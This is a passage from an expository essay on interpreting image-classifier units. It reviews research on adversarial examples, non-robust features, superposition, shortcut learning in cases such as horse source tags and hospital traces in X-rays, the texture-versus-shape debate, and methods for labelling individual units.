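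In a stranger version, Wallace used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace explains this as distillation, a standard technique for training one network on the outputs of another. The wrong labels depend on what the first network responds to, so a second network trained on them can partly reconstruct the first. On this view, the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, and this kind of learning does not require adversarial alterations.

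Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect also appears when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot just be recovering the first one's weights. The second must be learning features from the first, and these must be useful, or it would do badly on real photographs. For instance, a mediocre network might label anything with a green background a frog. A network trained on its mistakes would learn to associate green with "frog", and would often be right. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's altered pictures also matched the attacked network's answers, but a new network trained on those pictures did not learn to behave like the attacked one.

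The reply is convincing for the experiment with fixed targets. Wallace's wrong labels reflected patterns already in the unaltered pictures. A fixed target, however, depended only on the picture's class, so whatever led the new network to the correct classes came from the alterations. Still, Wallace's clothing experiment is a reason not to read too much into the word "feature". A pattern that helps to distinguish digits can also occur in pictures of dresses, so a pattern can be useful for identifying a class without being a sign of that class wherever it appears.

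The experiment with random targets is weaker evidence. To test whether the attacks had added traces of robust features, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target pictures, it classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing. Goh describes this as a weak lower bound on the leakage, because a more flexible classifier might find more. The same kind of classifier scored 6.81% after training on the fixed-target pictures, which showed no sign of leakage.

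### Usefulness under other training objectives

A pattern may help a network to predict people's labels and be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that non-robust features are like this. They made one collection of pictures containing only the robust features of a labelled-data classifier and another containing only its non-robust features. They then trained new networks on each collection with four objectives:

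- supervised training, which uses the labels in the usual way
- contrastive training, in which a network learns to give similar activations to differently altered versions of the same picture
- masked image modelling, in which it learns to fill in hidden patches
- diffusion training, in which it learns to remove added noise.

Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations to measure how much the network had learned about the classes. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same objective achieved with ordinary pictures, so a score of 1 means that no accuracy was lost. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 under diffusion training. The robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four objectives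 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when those networks shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", where a paradigm is a training objective.

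This is a reason to doubt that the faint patterns are signs of dogs in any deep sense, since a real sign should help with several tasks. But it doesn't show that a supervised classifier makes an error by using them, because they predict the labels of new photographs. Some of the drop may also be due to the other training objectives. Contrastive training is designed to make a network ignore certain changes in appearance, and a network that fills in patches or removes noise may gain little from patterns that barely affect the pixel values. A description of a unit in a supervised classifier should depend on whether that classifier uses the pattern.

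### Measuring how many examples are bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. They trained four copies of the attacked network with the same data and procedure but different random starting weights. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much the copies' average output changed from the original picture to the altered one, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between unaltered pictures of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond to the altered picture roughly as if it belonged to the target class. A score near 0 means that the alteration affected only the attacked network, and they call such examples adversarial bugs.

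They checked the distinction in two ways. The first applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Training with these transformations teaches a network features that survive them, so adversarial examples that depend on learned features should survive them too. After the transformations, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label, compared with 3.9% of examples designed not to transfer. Of the latter, 85.7% returned to the original picture's label. In these tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

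The other check was to train new networks on each kind of example. With fixed targets, a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 33.4% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 7.8% for one trained on non-transferring examples. With random targets, the figures were 62.0% and 11.3%.

The proportion of ordinary adversarial examples that are bugs depends on the size of the attack. The table gives the share of successful examples that scored below 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

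| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very small changes to an image often succeed by exploiting bugs. But at 8/255, the usual bound for CIFAR-10, almost every successful example also affected the copies. Crawford and colleagues suggest that exploiting a bug takes a smaller change than exploiting a feature, but that the gradient tends to lead towards features once the bound is large enough.

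Sharpness-aware minimisation greatly reduced the share of bugs without making the shared features harder to manipulate. The average size of the change needed to manipulate them was 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses.

The researchers also used the measure to explain why networks trained on pictures filtered through a robust network are much less robust than the filter. In their replication, the new network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used as the filter. The new network had again learned non-robust features, from pictures meant to contain none. Fewer than one in ten of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.1, so bugs explain little of the difference. Crawford and colleagues infer that a dataset's features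 depend both on its pictures and on how a network processes them.

The measure treats a response as a bug if the copies don't share it. One network could learn a useful pattern that the other four missed, and the measure would then wrongly count an attack on that pattern as a bug. The failed retraining suggests that this is uncommon, at least among examples designed not to transfer. The researchers also say that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, so the cut-off of 0.1 is a matter of convenience.

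### Superposition and interference

A third account attributes the weakness to how networks store features. A layer with 512 units has 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm when most features are inactive for any given picture.

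To see what an attacker can do with it, let v<sub>i</sub> be the direction for feature i, with length 1, and let a<sub>i</sub> be the strength of that feature in a picture. The layer's activations are the sum of all the a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the value that the network gets when it reads off feature j:

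a<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>j</sub> · v<sub>i</sub>).

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is interference from all the other features, each multiplied by its overlap with feature j. An overlap of 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, either positively or negatively. Suppose 500 other features overlap with a dog feature by that amount. A photograph that activates ten of them at strength 1 shifts the dog reading by at most 0.4, and usually by much less because the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. An attacker who shifts all 500 features by 0.05, each in whichever direction raises the dog reading, adds 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1. A dog feature at full strength would add the same amount, but the attacker has added nothing that resembles a dog. This is the earlier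 argument about many small pixel changes, applied to features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

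In a real image classifier, the researchers could test only one direction, the effect of adversarial training on superposition. They compared ResNet18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. To do this they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features than unaltered ones, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage.

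Nobody can yet count a real classifier's features directly, so reconstruction error is only a proxy that could fall for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to vary the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. They therefore could not say how much of a real network's vulnerability is due to superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues partly filled this gap by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores in image classifiers, so that 100 classes had to share as few as 20 dimensions. The overlaps between class directions predicted the structure of successful attacks on these classifiers. In simpler synthetic networks, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but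 that networks can be vulnerable without it.

Superposition may also be compatible with the account based on non-robust features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to store and so reduced superposition. When features were rarely active, ordinarily trained networks kept all 100. But the strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones, which made the two groups easy to separate, and Elimadi did not test real classifiers.

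An attack through interference is hard to classify as either a learned feature or an error. The dog reading rises because of features unrelated to dogs, which looks like an error. But the overlap that allows this is part of an efficient arrangement that works well on ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis think a new network can learn from relabelled pictures because the attacks contain combinations of useful features, but they do not test this explanation separately.

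### Fine detail and its setting

The unaltered photographs that Zhang and colleagues studied show a similar dependence on combinations. Between 4.3% and 5.0% of the collection, depending on the networks compared, misled an ordinary network but not a robust one. This is an upper estimate of how often fine detail misleads, since any two networks disagree on some pictures and removing the detail corrected only a minority of the errors. Transplanting the detail into another photograph almost never produced the same wrong label. Putting it back into its own photograph restored the wrong label in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure had not destroyed the effect.

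The affected photographs also varied from network to network. For two networks of different designs, usually less than 15% of the photographs that misled either one misled both. Within one design, cropping 2% from the edges and resizing the pictures also changed which ones were affected. Of the 2,140 photographs that had misled the ordinary network but not the robust one, 738 no longer did so, while 873 others now did.

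The meaning of the fine detail therefore depends on its setting. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) reached a compatible conclusion in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, based on experiments with ordinarily trained networks. They found that non-robust features respond to small patterns that are typically entangled with larger, interpretable ones, and are not separate statistical quirks of the data. A faint pattern might then be a small part of how fur or an ear appears in pixels, and predict "dog" only in combination with the rest.

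### Processing artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are systematic and reproducible, but they arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but the drop comes from the train's motion relative to the listener. Someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

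His second example is closer to what happens in a network. Engineers often approximate a signal with a Fourier series, which is a sum of smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, reliably shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value nearby. In a recording of a heartbeat, it might help a doctor time the beats, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

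Non-robust features could be similar. A network's layer-by-layer processing of a picture may create patterns that predict the label but don't correspond to anything simple in the scene. Whether such a pattern counts as an error may depend on its intended use, as with the overshoot. Buckner also allows that some of these patterns may be real features of the world that people cannot perceive. For example, many birds have plumage colours that most humans can't see but animals with a fourth kind of colour receptor can.

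To tell the cases apart, Buckner suggests triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. Non-robust features pass this test across network designs, since attacks transfer between designs, but in experiments by Li and colleagues they largely fail it across training objectives. This is roughly what we would expect if the patterns come from supervised training on labelled pictures. Nobody has yet traced them to a particular step in the processing, although researchers did trace the checkerboard patterns in the output of early image generators to the way the generators enlarged an image, and changing that step reduced the patterns.

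Buckner also proposes sorting non-robust features into kinds, starting from two constructions in Goh (2019), *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. An ensemble combines many features that are nearly useless alone into a useful one, as the average of 900 weak features did in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner thinks scientists might want to keep ensembles, but he regards containments as unwanted artefacts because the robust part alone would predict the label at least as well.

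### What each account adds to a narrow description

The accounts agree about a unit's intrinsic function but disagree about which input patterns belong in a compact narrow description.

If an adversarial example depends on a learned feature, a description of what the unit detects should include that feature's faint pattern as well as the visible ones. A description of the dog unit might list fur, ear outlines and a certain arrangement of fine detail. Because the feature comes partly from the data, much of the description should also hold for other networks trained on the same pictures. Crawford and colleagues' measurements support this kind of description for attacks of the usual size on CIFAR-10.

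A bug is a poor candidate for the list, because the bugs would have to be listed again for each retrained copy. The description could leave them out, except for a note that the unit responds erratically to some pictures very close to ordinary ones. But calling these responses errors requires a standard from outside the intrinsic function, such as what the unit's training rewarded or how other copies respond.

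If features are in superposition, a unit could be described in terms of directions instead of separate patterns. The description would give the unit's own feature and its overlaps with the others, and one could use these to calculate how a combination of weak features activates the unit. Such a description is precise but may be long, and it is not fully narrow if the names of the other features still refer to things like wheels and grass.

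If the patterns are artefacts, the description should explain each one by the processing that produces it, just as we explain the Gibbs overshoot by how Fourier series work. That processing happens inside the network, so the description can be limited to the network. It could explain why the unit responds to the pattern, but not whether the pattern is also a good sign of a dog, which depends on the pictures the network receives.

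## What is a classifier tracking when it takes a shortcut?

A classifier may label an image "cow" because of the grass, or "pneumonia" because of the hospital that took the X-ray. Like non-robust features, these misleading cues predict the label in the training data, but people can often name them once they know where to look.

### Rules that fit the data and the rule that people intended

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) arranges decision rules in nested groups. The largest group contains every rule that assigns a class to each picture, and most of these are useless. Within it are the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. A smaller group also succeeds on new pictures from the same distribution, which excludes rules that only memorise the training set. The smallest group, which includes the intended rule, also works on out-of-distribution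 data, where conditions have changed. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on new pictures from the training distribution but fails on out-of-distribution data.

One toy example is a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels. When researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to sort by position.

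Nothing in the training pictures indicates that the network should sort by shape rather than position. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on what people want and which changes they test. If stars and moons always appeared in the same corners as in training, sorting by position would never fail, even though the network would compute the same function.

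### Animals in unfamiliar places

The best-known example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial labelling service gave a picture of a cow in a pasture the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

That example was only an illustration, and their experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other cameras.

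The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably does not explain the difference. Backgrounds may explain some of it, but probably not all of it, because the error rate still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% when the researchers trained and tested on pictures cropped to a box around the animal. The boxes still included some background at their edges, and lighting and camera type also vary between locations.

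A more accurate label for this classifier's "coyote" output would mention both the animal and the conditions in which the training cameras had photographed it. Calling the output a background detector would be an overcorrection, because even at new locations the classifier chose the right one of 15 classes in 59% of the uncropped pictures.

### Horses and a photographer's tag

A much cleaner case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that computes statistics from small patches of the picture and feeds them to a linear classifier.

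The network and the older system were almost equal on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them) of 81.60% and 80.45%. The network led by 72.12% to 59.99% over all 20 classes. The researchers traced the horse scores to parts of the pictures using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole. The network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, while the older system's came mainly from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection's pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that the horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

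The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older system no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older system classified the picture as a horse. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

"Tag detector" is a better label than "horse detector", but incomplete. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse pictures by which pixels had mattered to the older system, and found four groups. The tag mattered most in two of them, the horse and rider in a third, and the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition in the fourth.

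### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random scan with pneumonia scores higher than a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

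| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, on new scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH together | 0.931 |
| Network, on new scans from Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| Network, on new scans from the NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Network, on scans from Indiana | 0.815 |
| Rule that uses only the name of the hospital, on Mount Sinai and the NIH together | 0.861 |

The last row shows how much knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two training collections, and the NIH supplied 80% of the scans without pneumonia. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan therefore does well while ignoring what the lungs look like. The rule can't rank scans from the same hospital, which probably explains why the network did worse on each hospital separately than on both together.

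A second network, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. But when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression may explain this.

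The best evidence that the pneumonia network uses such traces comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained it on 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' scans but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using which hospital a scan came from to predict pneumonia.

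COVID-19 datasets made the problem worse because they commonly took all the positive scans from one source and all the negative scans from another. Any systematic difference between the sources could then predict the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and their networks lost half of their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. Performance still dropped on outside scans when both groups came from one region of Spain.

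They also edited individual scans. X-rays carry markers that show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan multiplied the negative scan's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive scan's by about 280. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative scan, where they usually appeared in positive ones, multiplied its odds by about 700. Moving random patches of the same size changed the odds much less.

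Some of the shortcuts also worked at the new hospitals. The difference in how patients were positioned, for example, appeared in both datasets. A definition of shortcuts based on failure under new conditions may miss them, since a rule can pass the available tests and still not be the intended one. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube might do well in hospitals everywhere but miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

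### Texture or shape?

In the horse and X-ray cases, researchers could edit the suspected cue and watch the classifier's output change. This is harder with a property that runs through the whole object, such as its texture.

When a picture's shape and texture conflict, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly follow the texture, while people mostly follow the shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) report this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Many researchers had assumed that these networks recognise objects by building up their shapes. The study used style transfer to repaint one picture with the surface of another, producing, for instance, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. For this picture, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and no cat was among its top three answers. The same network design learned to use shape when its training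 pictures had been repainted in varied styles, so the preference for texture was not built into the design.

This result suggested a new label for many units. An "elephant" output might really be an elephant-skin detector.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test favoured this conclusion. The repainting carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background, so evidence for the texture's class was spread across the picture, while evidence for the shape's class was in one place. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

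They propose weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy is left. They cut each picture into 9 tiles and shuffled them to disrupt the overall shape. Shuffling 36 smaller tiles also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduces texture while keeping most edges. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on pictures from 16 everyday categories. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

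| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

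The ordinary ResNet50 kept most of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

The new test has weaknesses too. The comparison was uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between tiles that ordinary photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations only weaken a cue and may introduce artefacts.

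The two tests also measure different things. Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows when both are present, while weakening a cue shows whether the network can manage without it. A network could follow texture in every conflict and still do well on smoothed pictures by using shape. To check for this, Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports their view that networks rely more on shape than on the other cues in ordinary photographs. It does not show that the elephant answer for the repainted cat was a mistake in the original experiment, since a network can rely on both shape and texture.

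A replacement label can therefore be an artefact of the test that suggested it, just as the original label can be an artefact of the training data. "Elephant skin" fits the network's responses to one set of unusual pictures, and "pieces of elephant outline" fits its responses to another.

### Newer vision models

The ResNet50 that started the dispute is an old design, and some newer ones behave more like people. CLIP came closest in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. But newer designs are not always more humanlike. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when images were cut into 36 tiles and shuffled. Training data also matter, since the same ResNet50 design depended more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical ones.

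In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how well texture predicts the label. They assigned a texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, laid one faintly over each picture, and controlled the probability p that it matched the object. They then trained simple classifiers on the outputs of fixed image networks, including ConvNeXt, CLIP-style and DINOv2 models, and tested the classifiers on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

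| Texture matches the object in training | Answers with the object | Answers with the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (no better than chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

These figures are averages over seven ways of representing the pictures. Nested rules can explain the sharp change between 75% and 100%. As long as some training pictures have the wrong texture, a rule based on texture alone makes errors, and training penalises them. At 100% the rule makes no errors, so nothing in the data favours using the object instead of the texture.

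In a separate experiment with artificial shapes, a small transformer, which lacks the fixed local filters of convolutional networks, also learned the texture shortcut. It scored 100% on pictures like its training pictures and 3.8% when shape and texture conflicted. Good early training didn't give lasting protection either. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 with uninformative textures, then continued with highly predictive ones. After one pass through the data in the second stage, accuracy on conflicting pictures fell from 30.5% to 4.7%.

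The textures were artificial, and the experiments with fixed systems tested only what a classifier added on top will learn, so they don't show which shortcuts the large systems learned in their own training. Neither study tested the largest commercial models of 2026. Still, the results make it unlikely that a better network design alone will remove shortcuts.

### A better label or no label?

When a "horse" output responds to a source tag rather than to horses, we can still describe it by what it detects in the world. "Tag detector" is a distal label just as "horse detector" is, because a source tag is a thing in the world, as are grass, a metal token and a hospital. A shortcut is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a narrow description, which covers only the computation.

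Researchers often call such classifiers "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how careful study showed that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. This finding replaced the earlier account of what Hans responded to, and it required no description of his nervous system.

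The new label, "tag detector", explains both the missed horse and the misclassified sports car. A short, narrow description, such as "small lettering in the lower left corner", would explain them too. But the distal label also explains why the rule succeeded on the benchmark, where photographs of horses often came with a tag.

In the hospital case, the distal label, "scan from Mount Sinai", is also the only short one available. Nobody has a comparably short description of the pixel patterns that identify the hospital, since most regions of the image contain some. Replacing "pneumonia" with a narrow description of those patterns would therefore replace a brief explanation with a very long one.

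But a better distal label has the same weakness as the label it replaces. A network can identify a hospital only through traces that the hospital's scanners, tokens and software leave in the image. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly separate Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its inpatient scans, and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. If the hospital bought new machines, a "Mount Sinai detector" might well stop responding to the hospital's scans. Researchers could then rename the detector after a machine, but they would need to test that label too.

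### Cues that are not in the scene

Some shortcuts fit this argument less well because the cue is a property of the image rather than of anything photographed. In the star and moon pictures, the cue was position. "A bright patch at the top right or bottom left" describes that rule completely, and naming an object would not describe it better.

The neural network that ignored the horse tags had a shortcut of this kind for aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so software padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. "Uniform blue strips at the border" describes the input pattern it detected more accurately than "sky" does. The blue came from the sky, but calling the network a sky detector would wrongly suggest that any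 visible sky has the same effect.

Sharpness and contrast are similar cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one shortcut. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive scans from its negative ones, the shortcut is available in that dataset. Both shortcuts were available in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but three collections that medical professionals had assembled showed neither. A classifier that used sharpness would be responding to a property of the image. The distal alternative is that it would be tracking whatever made the positive scans sharper or blurrier, which may differ between sources.

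The case for a distal label depends on whether the varied patterns that activate a unit have a common source in the world. The traces of a hospital look different in different parts of a scan, but they all come from the hospital. The blue strips all look alike but could come from the sky, a blue wall or a change to the software, so a label that names the pattern describes them better. Texture is an intermediate case, because "elephant skin" names part of an animal but the repainted cat had only the look of elephant skin.

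### Shortcuts and non-robust features

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, because they exploit predictive patterns that people would not use. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) review current definitions in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* and find that some researchers define a shortcut by its failure when the data change, others by its lack of a causal connection with the label, and others by its fragility under adversarial changes. A cue can therefore count as a shortcut under one definition but not another.

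The horse tag shows why a feature's fragility should be kept separate from whether it is a shortcut. An attacker who can change each pixel value by only 8/255 can't erase clear lettering, so the tag could count as a robustly useful feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Adversarial training then wouldn't teach a network to ignore it. Conversely, a non-robust feature in the animal's fur would be fragile but might still work on photographs from a new place.

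In practice, shortcuts are easier to label than non-robust features because researchers know the source of many of them. Zech and colleagues could link invisible traces to a hospital because each scan came with a record of where it was taken. CIFAR-10 pictures have no comparable record. If they did, researchers could test whether some non-robust features also come from a particular source, and could give those that do a distal label even though nobody can see them.

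## Do the labels given to single units hold up on new images?

The labels "horse" and "pneumonia" belonged to output units, whereas researchers have to infer a hidden unit's label from the inputs that activate it. The label usually fits the images it was inferred from, but it may fail on new images for two reasons. It may name the wrong property, in which case a better label could replace it. Or the unit may respond to such a mixture of things that the unit was the wrong thing to label.

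### How researchers choose a label

The simplest way to label a unit is to collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they share, as Zhou and colleagues' paid workers did. This leaves out images that activate the unit less strongly. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a unit's behaviour sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations, so a label that fits the top images may not fit the rest.

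Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares regions within pictures. It needs a collection in which people have outlined the concepts they see. For each picture x, let M(x) be the pixels where the unit's activation is among its highest, and C(x) the pixels that people marked as showing the concept. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ<sub>x</sub> |M(x) ∩ C(x)| / Σ<sub>x</sub> |M(x) ∪ C(x)|.

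The score equals 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples reach only about 0.30. If the two regions are equally large, a score of 0.30 means that each covers about 46% of the other, and 0.04 means about 8%. But a low score can also come from a label that is slightly too broad. A unit that marked exactly the head of every dog would score only 0.2 for "dog" if heads made up a fifth of the dogs' area.

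A third method synthesises a picture. Starting from noise, a program adjusts the pixels step by step to find

the x that maximises a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking pictures and λ sets its weight. This is the attacker's procedure with a different goal. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, point out its advantage over photographs, which is that everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation. A lawn that merely accompanies dogs should not appear. However, Freiesleben objects that the result varies with the starting image, the exact objective and the random seed, and that people tend to find familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures. The penalty adds to this problem, because it favours pictures that people can interpret. When Salvatore and colleagues searched from noise, they mostly got pictures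 that still looked like noise.

In the newest method, a language model writes the label after reading descriptions of inputs and the unit's activations on them. A language model then uses only that label to predict the unit's activations on further inputs. The correlation between the predicted and real activations determines the label's score.

### Units that respond to dog heads

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier that has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. Some of its hidden units seem to respond to dog heads from any angle. In slides for the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks whether one of these units might instead respond to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. Photographs of dogs cannot easily settle this, because a dog's head normally has both. The picture synthesised for the unit combined a snout, eyes and fur in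 the arrangement of a head, which counts against both simpler labels.

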